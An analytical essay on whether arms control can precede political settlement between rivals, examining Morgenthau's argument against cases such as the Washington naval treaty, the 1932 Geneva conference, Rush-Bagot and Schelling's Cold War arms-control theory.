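# Can arms control come before political settlement between rival powers?

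## What would it mean for arms control to come first?

Arms control is agreed restraint between states on the weapons they build, test, deploy or use. Its best-known cases come from the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to stop most nuclear testing (1963), keep nuclear weapons from spreading to more countries (1968) and cap their long-range missiles and missile defences (1972). The two governments were enemies both when they began negotiating and after they signed.

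Hans Morgenthau, a leading theorist of international politics at the University of Chicago, had argued that limits on arms could not be the first step out of such a conflict, because the conflict is the reason states arm. The Harvard Crimson, a student newspaper, reported a lecture he gave in the summer of 1960 under the headline *Morgenthau Connects Disarmament With Solution of Political Conflicts*. He said that "underlying, unsolved political conflicts" made any meaningful move toward disarmament impossible. The test ban came three years later, though no treaty had settled the largest of those conflicts, the one over Germany. Morgenthau may have been wrong, or a test ban may be too small to count as the kind of limit he had in mind. It is also possible that the two sides had by then settled more than they cared to admit.

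People still argue about whether arms control can come before political settlement. In August 2026 the National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, restated the strategist Colin Gray's view that "arms control must fail" between politically hostile states. It also warned that a government that expects the talks themselves to improve relations will want to protect them, and so will be slow to object when the other side cheats. The question now also applies to the United States and China, which compete over artificial intelligence, Taiwan and trade but may both want to prevent AI accidents.

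### The dispute and the weapons

After Germany's defeat in 1945, the United States, Britain, France and the Soviet Union each occupied part of the country. Berlin, the capital, lay well inside the Soviet part, and the four powers split the city too. They could not agree on a single German government, and by the end of 1949 there were two German states, a western one tied to Washington and an eastern one tied to Moscow. West Berlin was a Western outpost inside the eastern state. Moscow had already tried to make the Western powers give way in 1948 by cutting the land routes to West Berlin, and it reopened them only after Western aircraft had supplied the city for most of a year.

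The United States, Canada and ten European states founded NATO in 1949. The Soviet Union and its East European allies formed the Warsaw Pact in 1955, days after West Germany joined NATO. Western governments refused to recognise East Germany, although Moscow pressed them to. In 1961 the East German government built a wall through Berlin to stop its citizens from leaving.

Both sides meanwhile built nuclear arsenals. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, four years after the United States. In *Arms Control*, a 1960 special issue of the American scholarly journal *Daedalus*, Donald Brennan, a mathematician who worked on defence problems, estimated that a Soviet attack could already kill tens of millions of Americans and might be able to kill 90 percent of the population by the late 1960s. The arsenals and the German question were hard to separate. As the Foreign Policy Research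 Institute's *Arms Control in the Cold War* recounts, NATO feared that the larger Warsaw Pact armies would overrun Western Europe, and it threatened to answer even a non-nuclear invasion with nuclear weapons. According to *The Long Shadow of the Past* (2024), Chancellor Konrad Adenauer had to renounce developing nuclear weapons on West German soil in 1954 before his country could rearm and join the alliance.

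### Disarmament, arms control and settlement

Disarmament means reducing or abolishing weapons, usually to end an arms race. SuperSummary's *Politics Among Nations*, a study guide to Morgenthau's main book, gives his definition as the reduction or elimination of armaments "for the purpose of ending the armaments race". Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, for example, Washington and Moscow destroyed a whole class of weapon, the Americans their Pershing and ground-launched cruise missiles and the Soviets their SS-20s.

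Arms control is broader than disarmament. It covers any agreed restraint on the type, number, testing, deployment or use of weapons, including measures that cut no weapons. One of the two 1972 agreements froze each side's long-range land-based and submarine-based missiles at about their existing numbers, without requiring either side to scrap any. Brennan allowed that arms control could even include an increase in some kinds of weapon, if the increase made both countries safer. According to Wheeler (2006), in *International Security Negotiations*, the most widely accepted definition is the one Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin wrote in the early 1960s, in which the purpose of arms control is to make war less likely, less violent and less costly to prepare for, and reducing weapons may or may not serve those ends.

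The answer depends partly on how broadly arms control is defined. Brennan included unspoken restraint, such as the Second World War armies' decision not to use gas on one another and the unarmed border between the United States and Canada. If the gas case counts, enemies can obviously control arms before they settle anything, since those armies were fighting a total war. Defining the term so broadly makes the question too easy to answer. Brennan noted that many of his colleagues reserved the term for restraint that both sides had explicitly agreed on, and their definition is better for testing a claim about agreements. An agreement still need not be a treaty. Larsen and Wirtz (2009), in *Arms Control and Cooperative Security*, also count informal and verbal undertakings, including the parallel nuclear initiatives that leaders in Washington and Moscow announced in 1991 and 1992.

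Older documents need careful reading because the terms "arms control" and "disarmament" were themselves in dispute. The United Nations has long used "disarmament" for everything from small confidence-building steps to the abolition of all weapons, as the reference article *Arms Control and Disarmament* explains. Soviet officials kept the two terms strictly apart and used "arms control" as a term of abuse. According to Wolfe's *Soviet Influences on an Arms Control Environment* (1964), they associated it with legalizing nuclear war, making the arms race respectable, and spying under cover of inspection.

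A limited agreement is an arms control agreement that rivals make on one narrow matter while their wider conflict continues. The 1963 test ban is the standard case. It prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but did not address Berlin or the size of anyone's arsenal. It did little to reduce testing, which moved underground. According to the Foreign Policy Research Institute, 54 percent of all American tests between 1945 and 1980 took place after the ban.

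In a political settlement, both sides accept an answer to the dispute that divides them, such as who controls a territory. They may do so in a treaty, as in 1990, when the four wartime powers and the two German states agreed on the terms for a united Germany and on its borders. They may also do so in practice, by no longer contesting the matter. Settlements of this second kind cause most of the difficulty in judging from the historical record whether arms control came first.

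Once disarmament is distinguished from arms control, Morgenthau and his critics seem closer than the puzzle suggests. His 1960 lecture was about disarmament, which he thought impossible until the two sides stopped fearing each other. In the same lecture he found some hope in the test-ban talks at Geneva, which he called symbols of the ability of both sides to "reach limited technical agreement". William Fox, a political scientist at Columbia University, took a similar line in Daedalus that autumn. Complete disarmament, he wrote, would "certainly not precede the easing" of disputes such as the one over divided Germany, but narrower agreements might be possible if each side judged that it gained more than it gave up. So hardly anyone denied that enemies could reach limited agreements, but they disagreed about how much those agreements were worth and whether they would lead to anything further.

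### Reaching, lasting, helping

"Can arms control come first?" is therefore too blunt a question to put to a case. It contains three separate ones, and the answers can differ:

1. Can rivals reach an agreement before they settle their dispute?
2. Does the agreement last if they never settle?
3. Does it help to bring a settlement about?

Whether rivals can reach an arms agreement before a political settlement is mostly a matter of checking when they signed and what was still in dispute that day. It is much easier for an agreement to precede a settlement than to cause one. Until the late 1950s, according to Larsen and Wirtz, the usual assumption was that tension had to relax before any substantial agreement on arms. The founders of arms control theory dropped this assumption because they thought the danger of nuclear war gave both powers a reason to deal with each other despite their other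 disputes. They made the fairly modest claim that governments could work on arms and political disputes at the same time.

Reaching an arms control agreement does not ensure that it will last, as the nuclear test moratorium shows. In 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped nuclear testing while they negotiated a permanent ban. In September 1961, a few weeks after the Berlin Wall went up, Moscow started testing again. *Working with the Adversary* (2023), a study by the American defence research organisation CNA, classes the episode as a success that ended in failure. It attributes the failure to doubts about verification (checking that the other side is keeping the agreement), domestic pressure to resume testing, and each government's wish to win over world opinion. Agreements that hold while relations are calm tell us little about whether they can last, so the informative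 cases are those in which relations worsened and the two sides either kept to the agreement or abandoned it.

Whether an agreement helps to bring about a settlement is the hardest question to judge, because it is about causes. One old answer was that weapons cause hostility between rivals. *Arms and the Man*, an essay in the American political magazine Dissent, lists among the disarmers' catch-phrases the idea that weapons are a source of tension "rather than a reflection" of it. If so, removing them should reduce the hostility. Fox, more cautiously, thought that governments bargain closely over arms because they distrust each other, and that trust, if it ever came, would be "a consequence, and not a condition, of arms control". He was answering his contemporaries' complaint that the problem was circular. *The Diplomacy of Disarmament*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace pamphlet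 from the same period, quotes the saying that there can be "no trust without disarmament and no disarmament without trust".

In *House of Cards*, Gray denied that arms control ever improves political relations. He reviewed the naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s and the nuclear talks from 1969 onward, and concluded that the successes and failures of arms control had merely reflected the state of international relations. A historian can agree with him and still think that enemies reach useful agreements. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's speaker takes roughly this view, saying that the 1963 treaty showed the two powers could find common ground despite their hostility, but that "real arms control" became possible "only when it was no longer necessary". These two judgements are consistent because the first is about reaching an agreement and the second is about how far agreements could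 go before the politics changed.

### When does a dispute count as settled?

Political settlement comes in degrees. Relations can warm for a while without anyone giving up a claim. Two governments can stop contesting a border without saying so. They can sign a declaration that the border stands, and years later a treaty that settles the matter permanently. Germany went through something like all of these, and whether rivals can reach arms control before settlement depends heavily on which of them counts as settlement.

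| If one dates the settlement over Germany to | because | these agreements came before it |
|---|---|---|
| 1963 | both powers were by then willing to live with a divided Germany | test moratorium (1958), Antarctic Treaty (1959) |
| 1975 | both signed a declaration at Helsinki that Europe's frontiers were inviolable | those two, the test ban (1963), the Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) and the missile agreements of 1972 |
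| 1990 | a treaty set the terms for a united Germany | all of those, and the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles |

On the earliest date for the political settlement, arms control almost never came first. The moratorium collapsed, and Brennan thought the agreement to keep weapons out of Antarctica "rather insubstantial". On the latest date, arms control nearly always came first. The early date has serious proponents, chiefly the historian Marc Trachtenberg. His *A Constructed Peace* (1999) starts from the observation that America and Russia were both willing to live with the status quo in Europe, and traces how a stable system had taken shape by 1963. Some people at the time also suspected a connection between arms control and a settlement. *Cold War*, a Time news report from the summer of the test ban, describes West German fears that the treaty, together with a proposed non-aggression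 pact, would raise East Germany's standing. President Kennedy replied that countries that do not recognise each other still sign treaties together.

This leads to a second trap. Someone who holds that settlement must come before arms control can explain away any treaty between enemies by finding a summit, a lull or a friendlier speech in the year or two before it and calling that the settlement. If they do this every time, no treaty can count against the theory, and it predicts nothing. The talks themselves are poor evidence of a thaw. As Maurer points out in *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018), scholars often read negotiations as a sign that states are becoming more cooperative, but states also negotiate to gain an advantage. Gray's position can be protected in another way too. His publisher sums it up with the columnist George Will's phrase that arms control agreements between hostile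 states are "either impossible or unimportant", so any agreement that enemies do sign can be dismissed as unimportant.

"Settlement" and "important" both need to be defined before looking at the cases. A settlement has to concern the dispute itself, not just improve the mood. Both sides have to accept it, and the evidence that they did has to come from outside the arms agreement, such as a demand that one side stopped making, a government it recognised, or records of what leaders told each other in private. An agreement is important if at least one side gave up something it wanted and could otherwise have had. This is a high bar. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's speaker judges that neither side gave up a single weapon system it really wanted in the whole period up to 1979.

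### What would count against each side

One clear counterexample would refute Gray's "must fail" claim. It would have to be an agreement that rivals signed while their dispute was open by the standard above, that required at least one of them to give something up, and that both kept through a later crisis. Morgenthau's position is harder to refute because he left room for limited technical agreements. Evidence against him would have to show that such an agreement helped end the conflict, for instance records in which leaders accepted a political bargain because an earlier arms agreement had reassured them.

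The founders' theory of arms control would be hard to defend if every important agreement came after a political settlement and those made before one were all trivial. It would also be hard to defend if agreements collapsed whenever relations worsened, because the shared fear of nuclear war was supposed to sustain them even then. It would take a pattern of such collapses, rather than one or two, to settle the question.

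Advocates of putting arms control first can also explain away failure. Fox wrote that no plan could work if either side wanted world domination rather than security. He may well have been right, but after any failure it is easy to decide that the other side wanted domination. As with "settlement," that judgment should rest on evidence other than the fate of the treaty, in this case evidence of what the government wanted.

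## What did Morgenthau argue, and do his own cases support him?

Morgenthau set out his case in the disarmament chapter of *Politics Among Nations*, a textbook he published in 1948 and revised into the 1970s. In *The Tragic Vision of Politics*, Lebow calls him "the intellectual father of postwar realism", the school of thought that explains states' actions by their pursuit of power and security. Between the wars, many Europeans and Americans believed that arms races cause wars, and that governments could therefore prevent the next war by getting rid of weapons. Morgenthau thought they had cause and effect the wrong way round.

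### Why politics had to come first

Morgenthau wrote that people "have arms because they deem it necessary to fight," and that if someone took their arms away, they would use their fists or make new ones. In his view, a government that wants to dominate a region, or to stop a rival from dominating it, likewise builds the forces it thinks the contest requires. Competition in arms therefore reflects competition for power and is also one of the means of pursuing it. Two governments that make incompatible claims to power will also disagree about how many weapons each should have.

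A treaty to reduce weapons has to fix a ratio, meaning how much each side may keep compared with the other. It also needs a standard for allotting weapons within that ratio, because negotiators have to weigh one country's tanks against another's fortresses or trained reservists. Morgenthau thought neither question had a technical answer. If a ratio lets one side win a war, the other side will refuse it. If it lets neither side win, it will not suit a government that hopes to change something by force or threat. Delegates who argue about ratios are therefore still arguing about the original dispute.

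Morgenthau concluded that rival powers must first agree on a distribution of power that both can accept. They can then limit their forces, which will help to calm relations further. He considered disarmament an indispensable part of a general settlement, but thought it could not come first.

Morgenthau made a similar complaint about the United Nations. He argued that the victors of the First World War had settled the new order before they gave the League of Nations the job of guarding it, whereas the victors of the Second World War founded the United Nations in 1945 to preserve a status quo they had not yet agreed on.

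One step in the argument is weaker than the rest, because Morgenthau granted in the same chapter that an arms race worsens a political struggle through the fear and expense it causes, and that disarmament eases tension. If so, arms races and political conflict make each other worse. Suppose two states have a modest quarrel over a province but have enlarged their armies mostly out of fear of each other. They might find it easier to stop enlarging the armies than to divide the province, and the province might then matter less to them. In 1950 John Herz, another German émigré scholar, called this trap the security dilemma, in which the measures one state takes to protect itself frighten its neighbour into doing the same. *Arms Control and Disarmament* argues that after 1950 weapons systems "took on a political character", and it quotes Mikhail Gorbachev, the last Soviet leader, who called the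 arms race "both a result of the Cold War and a cause".

Whether politics must come first depends on how much of the hostility comes from the dispute and how much from the weapons, which may differ from one rivalry to another. Logic alone cannot settle this, and Morgenthau relied on history to show that the dispute was usually what mattered.

### Fifteen battleships against nine

The Washington Naval Conference shows how the ratio problem works, because the governments there came close to failing over a single number. The United States, Britain and Japan had all come out of the First World War with large shipbuilding programmes. On the opening day, in November 1921, the American Secretary of State, Charles Evans Hughes, proposed that they stop building battleships for ten years and scrap sixty-six that they already had or had begun. The treaty of February 1922 set these limits on the battleship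 fleets that each country would eventually have:

| Country | Battleship limit (tons) | Equivalent in ships of the maximum size, 35,000 tons | Percentage of the American limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 15 | 100 |
| British Empire | 525,000 | 15 | 100 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 9 | 60 |
| France | 175,000 | 5 | 33 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 5 | 33 |

Japan's delegates had asked for 70 percent of the American figure, which would have been 367,500 tons, or ten and a half ships instead of nine. The difference mattered because Japanese naval doctrine held that an attacking fleet had to be at least 50 percent larger than the defending one. Fifteen American ships would have had a large enough advantage to attack nine Japanese ships (1.67 to 1) but not ten and a half (1.43 to 1).

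Distance also mattered, because naval planners of the period reckoned that a fleet lost about a tenth of its fighting strength for every thousand miles it sailed from its base. Fifteen American battleships sailing the roughly 3,400 nautical miles from Pearl Harbor to Yokohama would arrive with the strength of about ten, slightly more than Japan's nine at a 60 percent ratio and slightly less than its ten and a half at 70 percent. If the Americans built a major base on Guam, some 1,350 miles from Yokohama, their fleet would arrive with the strength of thirteen, and Japan would be weaker even at 70 percent. If they had no base nearer than Hawaii and had to fight for the Philippines, 4,800 miles away, they would arrive with the strength of fewer than eight, and Japan would have the advantage even at 60 percent.

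Nobody could judge whether 60 percent was fair without deciding whether the American fleet should be able to fight near the coast of Japan, or whether Japan was entitled to dominate the western Pacific. Those were the political questions between the two countries, as one would expect from Morgenthau's argument.

The delegates also disagreed about what to count. Hughes included ships under construction, while the Japanese wanted to count only finished ones, which raised Japan's share. They argued for weeks over the *Mutsu*, a battleship that the Americans listed as unfinished and the Japanese insisted was complete. Japan kept it, and the Americans and the British got extra ships in return.

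The conference resolved the dispute over the ratio by dealing with the politics at the same time. In the naval treaty, the United States, Britain and Japan agreed not to build new fortifications or naval bases across much of the western Pacific, including Guam, the Philippines, Hong Kong and Japan's outlying islands. By the planners' rule, keeping the American fleet at Pearl Harbor rather than Guam was worth about twenty points of ratio to Japan, twice what it had conceded. American code-breakers were reading Tokyo's telegrams to its delegation and knew that the Japanese government would accept 60 percent in return for the limits on fortifications. In a separate treaty, Britain, France, Japan and the United States agreed to respect one another's Pacific islands, and Britain gave up its alliance with Japan, which had worried Washington. Nine governments also promised to respect China's independence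 and territory.

Morgenthau could reasonably cite the Washington conference as support. Britain conceded naval equality to the United States fairly easily because neither seriously expected to fight the other. The French prime minister, Aristide Briand, told the conference that France could not cut its army without a guarantee against Germany. Nobody offered one, and the conference set no limits on armies. France also refused any limit on the total tonnage of its submarines and cruisers. The conference produced limits mainly where a political bargain accompanied them.

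At Washington, though, the arms deal and the political deal were made together, not in the order Morgenthau claimed. The naval treaty and the Pacific treaties came out of the same three months of bargaining, and Japan accepted the ratio in exchange for the clause on bases. The political deal also broke down first. The Japanese army seized Manchuria in September 1931, in breach of the promise about China, yet Japan stayed within its battleship limit until the treaty expired at the end of 1936. It had given notice two years earlier. At the next round of naval talks, Japan demanded equality and walked out in January 1936 when it was refused. By then Tokyo wanted to dominate East Asia and wanted a navy to match, so the end of the treaty fits Morgenthau's account better than Japan's compliance after 1931 does.

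Morgenthau also doubted that limits of this kind reduce armaments at all, since a limit on one weapon can shift the competition to another. The Washington treaty set no total for cruisers, and the navies built cruisers. Britain and the United States tried to agree on a total at Geneva in 1927 and failed. The British said they needed seventy to protect their sea routes, and the Americans wanted fewer and larger ships. This failure weakens Morgenthau's case, because the two governments could not agree on how to compare cruisers even though they had no political dispute that came close to war. A deadlock over ratios therefore does not prove that there is a deeper conflict behind it.

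Britain, the United States and Japan did extend limits to other types of warship at London in 1930, according to the US State Department. The agreement allowed Japan nearly 70 percent of the American tonnage in cruisers, destroyers and submarines (367,050 tons against 526,200). Even so, Japanese nationalists treated it as a humiliation, and one of them shot the prime minister, Hamaguchi Osachi, that November.

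### Security and equality at Geneva

Of Morgenthau's cases, the World Disarmament Conference supports him best. It opened in Geneva in February 1932 with about sixty governments, and its central dispute was between France and Germany. The Treaty of Versailles had cut the German army to 100,000 men and banned Germany from having tanks, military aircraft and submarines. The treaty described these limits as a first step toward limits on everyone. German governments said that the others must now disarm to Germany's level or let Germany rearm to theirs.

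France could not accept equality on those terms. Germany had about 65 million people to France's 42 million, as well as more industry, so if their armies were equal in size, Germany would have more to draw on. France's advantage in trained men and weapons made up for this. According to an interwar article in the Virginia Quarterly Review, the French position was that no disarmament conference could succeed until the legal guarantees of security were stronger, and that France could not abandon Poland and Romania even if nobody threatened France itself. Equality for Germany and security for France were therefore incompatible, because the dispute was over which country would be stronger in Europe.

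The standard for allotting forces ran into the same problem. According to the US State Department, the Americans wanted to calculate each army from the number of men needed to keep internal order, plus "some suitable contingent for defense". President Herbert Hoover's proposal of June 1932 based the number for internal order on the German army, which had 100,000 men for 65 million people. That ratio gives France, without its empire, about 65,000 men. The formula works well for these troops, which don't worry neighbours. The rest of the French army would count as the contingent for defence, and the formula doesn't settle how large it should be, because that depends on whom France expects to fight and who will help.

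The Americans also wanted to abolish submarines and offensive weapons, including tanks and heavy mobile artillery. Delegates could not agree on which weapons were offensive. Countries with large surface fleets thought submarines were offensive and battleships were not, but countries that relied on submarines disagreed.

In December 1932 five powers agreed on wording that both sides could sign, which promised Germany equality of rights within a system that gave security to all nations. It did not settle which demand would take priority. In March 1933 the British prime minister, Ramsay MacDonald, proposed specific numbers, including home armies of 200,000 each for France, Germany, Italy and Poland. Adolf Hitler had been chancellor since January, and in October Germany left both the conference and the League.

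One reasonable objection to Morgenthau's reading of Geneva is that the conference might have done better with a different German government. In April 1932 Chancellor Heinrich Brüning offered fairly modest terms, and the American and British leaders received them well, but the French prime minister, André Tardieu, did not come to the meeting and Brüning lost office the next month. Even Brüning wanted France to concede equality in principle, which was the political question.

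The other objection is that France may not have been negotiating in earnest. Tardieu's plan would have put civil aviation under international control and created an international police force to uphold the League. According to *France and the World Disarmament Conference*, papers in the French foreign ministry's archives support the view that the people who devised the plan "did not mean to disarm at all". Chirouf (1988), in *The French Approach to Disarmament Between 1920-1930*, similarly argues that the military designed policy in the previous decade to shield French defences from disarmament. If that is right, the delegates never really got as far as disagreeing over a ratio. But Morgenthau's explanation would still hold, because France opposed disarmament to keep its position against Germany.

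### An agreement that let Germany build

Morgenthau saw the naval agreement that Britain and Germany signed in June 1935 as an example of an agreement that is called disarmament but allows more arms. Versailles had allowed Germany six old battleships and no submarines. The new agreement limited the German fleet to 35 percent of the British one, and to 45 percent in submarines, with the right to reach equality in submarines later. Based on the battleship tonnage the Washington treaty allowed Britain, 35 percent came to 183,750 tons, or about five battleships of the largest kind. This limit was far above what Germany had, and German shipyards would need years to reach it.

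The agreement does count against a simple version of his claim. In March 1935 Hitler announced that Germany was bringing back conscription, in open breach of Versailles, and in April Britain joined France and Italy in condemning this. Britain and Germany then agreed on a naval ratio within weeks, without any political settlement. They could do so because they understood the ratio differently. Hitler hoped that if he accepted British superiority at sea, Britain would leave him free to expand on the Continent. The British wanted to avoid another naval race like the one before 1914 and had made no commitment about the Continent.

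That difference eventually undermined the agreement. Germany told Britain that its new battleships *Bismarck* and *Tirpitz* would displace 35,000 tons, but both exceeded 40,000. In December 1938 it claimed the right to match Britain in submarines, and in January 1939 Hitler approved a building plan that would break the 35 percent limit. He renounced the agreement that April, after Britain had promised to defend Poland. Germany had therefore never given up a ship it wanted and could have built by then. By the standard set out earlier, that makes the agreement unimportant. It shows that hostile states can agree on a ratio, but not that such a ratio restrains them.

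### The Great Lakes

The Rush-Bagot Agreement of 1817 is much harder for Morgenthau to explain, although he counted it among the few successes. In the War of 1812, Britain and the United States raced to build warships on the Great Lakes. By the end of the war, Britain had a ship of more than a hundred guns on Lake Ontario, and the Americans had begun two to match it. Richard Rush, the acting US Secretary of State, and Charles Bagot, the British minister in Washington, agreed that each country would keep only one vessel on Lake Ontario, two on the upper lakes and one on Lake Champlain. None could be larger than 100 tons or carry more than one eighteen-pound cannon. Both countries would dismantle the rest.

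The peace treaty of 1814 ended the war without resolving its causes, and it left parts of the border to commissioners. The two governments did not agree on the line from the Lake of the Woods to the Rocky Mountains until October 1818, on the Maine border until 1842, or on the Oregon border until 1846. So states that had fought each other less than three years earlier got rid of weapons by mutual agreement while they still disagreed about territory.

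The agreement also outlasted several crises and is still in force. In 1837 Canadian militia burned an American steamer that was supplying rebels, and in 1839 both sides sent troops to the disputed border with Maine. Neither government kept strictly to the terms. The British armed extra vessels after the rebellion, and in 1843 the Americans launched the *Michigan*, an iron warship several times over the tonnage limit. In 1864, when Confederate raiders were operating from Canada, Washington gave notice that it would withdraw, but changed its mind a few months later.

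Morgenthau might answer that both governments had in practice decided not to fight again, which would amount to a political settlement without a treaty. But the British would hardly have kept spending heavily on preparations for war with the United States if they had considered the matter closed. They rebuilt the fortress at Kingston, and between 1826 and 1832 they dug the Rideau Canal so that they could supply Upper Canada if the Americans cut the St Lawrence.

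Morgenthau could better answer the Rush-Bagot case by pointing to the kind of weapon involved. Niagara Falls and the rapids of the St Lawrence kept the warships on the lakes from reaching the sea. The ships were expensive to keep and had no use except against each other. Equality on the lakes did not affect the balance between the two navies elsewhere, and either side could start building again at six months' notice. The competition moved partly to forts, as it moved to cruisers a century later. So Rush-Bagot is a counterexample to the idea that rivals cannot reduce arms before they settle, but it covers a weapon that neither side much wanted to keep. The agreement may have helped bring about the border convention that followed eighteen months later, but it is at least as likely that both came from the same wish to save money after a long period of war.

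### What nuclear weapons changed

At first, negotiations over the atomic bomb followed the old pattern. In 1946 the United States offered to give up its bombs once an international authority controlled atomic energy everywhere, while the Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. Either order would have left one side exposed in the meantime.

By 1960 both countries had hydrogen bombs, and Morgenthau had begun to treat these weapons as a special case. *Morgenthau Connects Disarmament With Solution of Political Conflicts* records him calling atomic weapons the "only revolutionary fact" in the history of international relations. He dismissed conferences on reducing armaments as increasingly "a kind of ritual". But he thought the two powers had a "community of interests" in not destroying themselves, and that technology might produce a balance in which neither could destroy the other's attack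 forces. He considered keeping armaments within reasonable bounds the "realistic aim" for the American government. In the same lecture, he saw some hope in the test-ban talks.

Nuclear weapons loosen the ratio problem when neither side's force is vulnerable to attack. Suppose a government believes that a hundred warheads on its enemy's cities would be enough to deter any attack. If the enemy cannot find its submarines, it needs only a little over a hundred warheads, whether the enemy has 500 or 5,000. Battleships, by contrast, had to fight other battleships, so the worth of a fleet depended on the size of the enemy's. The ratio becomes important again only if one side can destroy the other's weapons before they are used. Suppose a country has 1,000 missiles in fixed silos, and each enemy warhead has an even chance of destroying its target. An enemy with 1,000 warheads would leave about 500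 missiles, which is plenty. An enemy with 5,000 could send five to each silo and would leave about 31. So two hostile states might agree to stop adding weapons without first agreeing on who should be stronger, as long as each was confident that enough of its force would survive. Thomas Schelling and his colleagues studied how enemies might reach such a bargain.

Critics thought that Morgenthau's school had been slow to see this. The Dissent essay mocks the realists for taking "the long view—backward" and notes that "there is no history of nineteenth-century negotiations on nuclear weapons". That is a fair criticism of the 1948 cases, which are all about ships and armies, but it is less fair to Morgenthau himself. In *The Four Paradoxes of Nuclear Strategy*, Morgenthau (1964) wrote that people's thoughts and institutions still belonged to an age that had passed. One of his four paradoxes was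 that governments pursued the nuclear arms race while trying to stop it.

He still had doubts about arms control. In the 1960 lecture he said that to want effective inspection systems was "to desire a utopia or not to want disarmament". Verification was the main obstacle in the test-ban talks, so he was hoping for a kind of agreement whose usual safeguard he thought unobtainable. He also held that real disarmament would require states to give up part of their sovereignty, and that only an agency above nations could effectively guarantee peace.

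Later editions of the textbook allowed for the nuclear exception. The disarmament chapter in the brief edition has a section headed "Arms Control in the Nuclear Age", which is not in the 1948 contents. That edition needs some care as evidence of what Morgenthau thought, because Kenneth Thompson, his former research assistant, revised the book after Morgenthau died in 1980. In the preface, Thompson explains that he substantially changed the treatment of détente (the easing of tension between the two powers in the 1970s) and of the nuclear problem, using Morgenthau's own writings where possible. He admitted that nobody could be certain Morgenthau would have put things that way.

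The essays Morgenthau published under his own name in his last years point in the same direction. Miyashita's bibliography of his works lists *Some Political Aspects of Disarmament* (1975) and *The Fallacy of Thinking Conventionally about Nuclear Weapons* (1977). In 1979 he wrote a magazine article, *Fighting the Last War*, on the American political debate over a new treaty on long-range missiles and bombers. A retrospective collection from ISODARCO, a school on disarmament based in Italy, names him among those who urged new thinking about nuclear weapons. The collection has the same title as the reference article, *Arms Control and Disarmament*. If nuclear weapons are different in kind, a quarrel over which side has more missiles repeats the quarrel over battleships, even though the numbers may no longer decide anything. Numbers still matter for tanks, aircraft and soldiers, so this reasoning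 does not solve the ratio problem for conventional forces.

### What the claim rules out

In Morgenthau's view, states cannot use disarmament to escape a conflict. If two states disagree about who should control a territory or dominate a region, and their forces would decide the matter, they will not agree to cut those forces substantially until they have agreed on the distribution of power. He would expect any earlier attempt to end as the 1932 Geneva disarmament conference did.

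Morgenthau's claim allows much more arms control than his reputation suggests. Rivals may limit weapons that would not decide their dispute, as Britain and the United States did on the Great Lakes. They may limit decisive weapons as part of a political bargain made in the same negotiations, as at Washington, though this fits his claim that settlement comes first only if "first" includes "at the same time". And they may stop adding nuclear weapons when both have enough. He left the size of a "limited technical agreement" vague, so a defender of his view could shrink or enlarge it to fit any treaty. The fairest test, by his own reasoning, is whether the weapons covered would change the outcome of the dispute.

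How much settlement he required is also uncertain, because he described it in two ways. In the textbook, the two sides need a distribution of power that satisfies both. In the 1960 lecture, they have to stop fearing each other, which is much harder. In a *Partisan Review* symposium, Morgenthau (1962) traced the Cold War in Europe to unsettled territorial issues, with Germany at the centre. He argued that the West's aims of uniting Germany and changing its eastern frontiers had proved impossible, and that continuing to proclaim them endangered either peace or the containment of the Soviet Union. If Washington dropped those aims and Moscow stopped trying to push the Western powers out of Berlin, the two could meet the textbook's condition while still pointing missiles at each other. They would not meet the lecture's condition until they no longer felt threatened by those missiles.

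## How can enemies gain by limiting arms while they remain enemies?

In 1961, Thomas Schelling, Morton Halperin and Hedley Bull argued that governments can be enemies and still share an interest in how each of them arms. By the stricter of Morgenthau's two conditions, the United States and the Soviet Union had to stop fearing each other before they could disarm, but Schelling thought their fear was a reason to negotiate. Schelling, a Harvard economist who studied bargaining, and Halperin, a political scientist, published *Strategy and Arms Control*, which became the standard statement of the theory. Bull, an Australian working in Britain, published *The Control of the Arms Race* the same year, with help from a study group that included Schelling.

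Schelling and Halperin's claim that the two powers had major reasons to cooperate over weapons was odd at the time. Most people who favoured disarmament in the 1950s saw it as an alternative to military policy. Robert Jervis points out in *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War* that even hardened cold warriors accepted that the two powers could deal with each other on some matters. But everyone assumed their conflict was sharpest over weapons.

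### A war that neither side wants

Schelling's essay in Daedalus starts from the weapons of 1960. Bombers stood on open runways, and the early missiles were easy to hit, so an attacker might destroy much of the enemy's force before it could leave the ground. A government that thought war was coming might therefore attack first even if it preferred peace. Its rival could work this out and would have the same reason to hurry. Schelling called this "the reciprocal fear of surprise attack".

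Suppose a government that does not want a war expects to lose 100 million people if its enemy strikes first, but 60 million if the government does. If it believes there is more than a 60 percent chance that the enemy is about to attack, it can expect to lose fewer people by attacking than by waiting. If both countries move their missiles into submarines, so that striking first would save only 5 million people, that threshold rises to 95 percent. This makes war less likely, even if neither country gives up its claim to Berlin.

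The core of the theory is that enemies share some interests. Schelling noted that neither side wanted a false alarm to start a war or a third country to drag it into one, and that both might save money by not building weapons that would only cancel each other out. He wrote that the common interest "does not depend on trust and good faith", and he suspected that pretending to trust each other would get in the way, because governments have to be frank about what they fear. Ancient rulers who hated each other exchanged hostages and drank from the same cup. Two countries are in much the same position when each can destroy the other's cities but not its missiles, because each holds the other's people hostage.

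By this reasoning, an inaccurate missile on a submarine is a good weapon, because it is useful for little except destroying cities and so gives its owner no temptation to strike first. An accurate missile in a fixed silo is a bad one. Arms control might therefore require more weapons of some kinds and might cost more than uncontrolled competition. Schelling was unsure whether a ban on nuclear tests would help, because further tests might lead to forces that were harder to destroy.

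Herman Kahn, another strategist of the period, put more faith in acting alone. According to *Rethinking the Unthinkable* (2019), he believed that the United States could reduce the nuclear danger as far as possible by choosing its own offensive and defensive weapons well. His critics replied that a choice that looked prudent in Washington could push Moscow to build more weapons or to shoot sooner. Schelling therefore wanted each government to care about the other's forces as well as its own.

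Schelling and Halperin's three aims were to prevent an unwanted war, to make war less violent, and to make it less costly to prepare for. These aims can conflict. Schelling and Halperin admitted that if the fear of total war was helping to prevent small wars, an agreement that reduced this fear might make small wars more likely. They thought this risk could be worth accepting.

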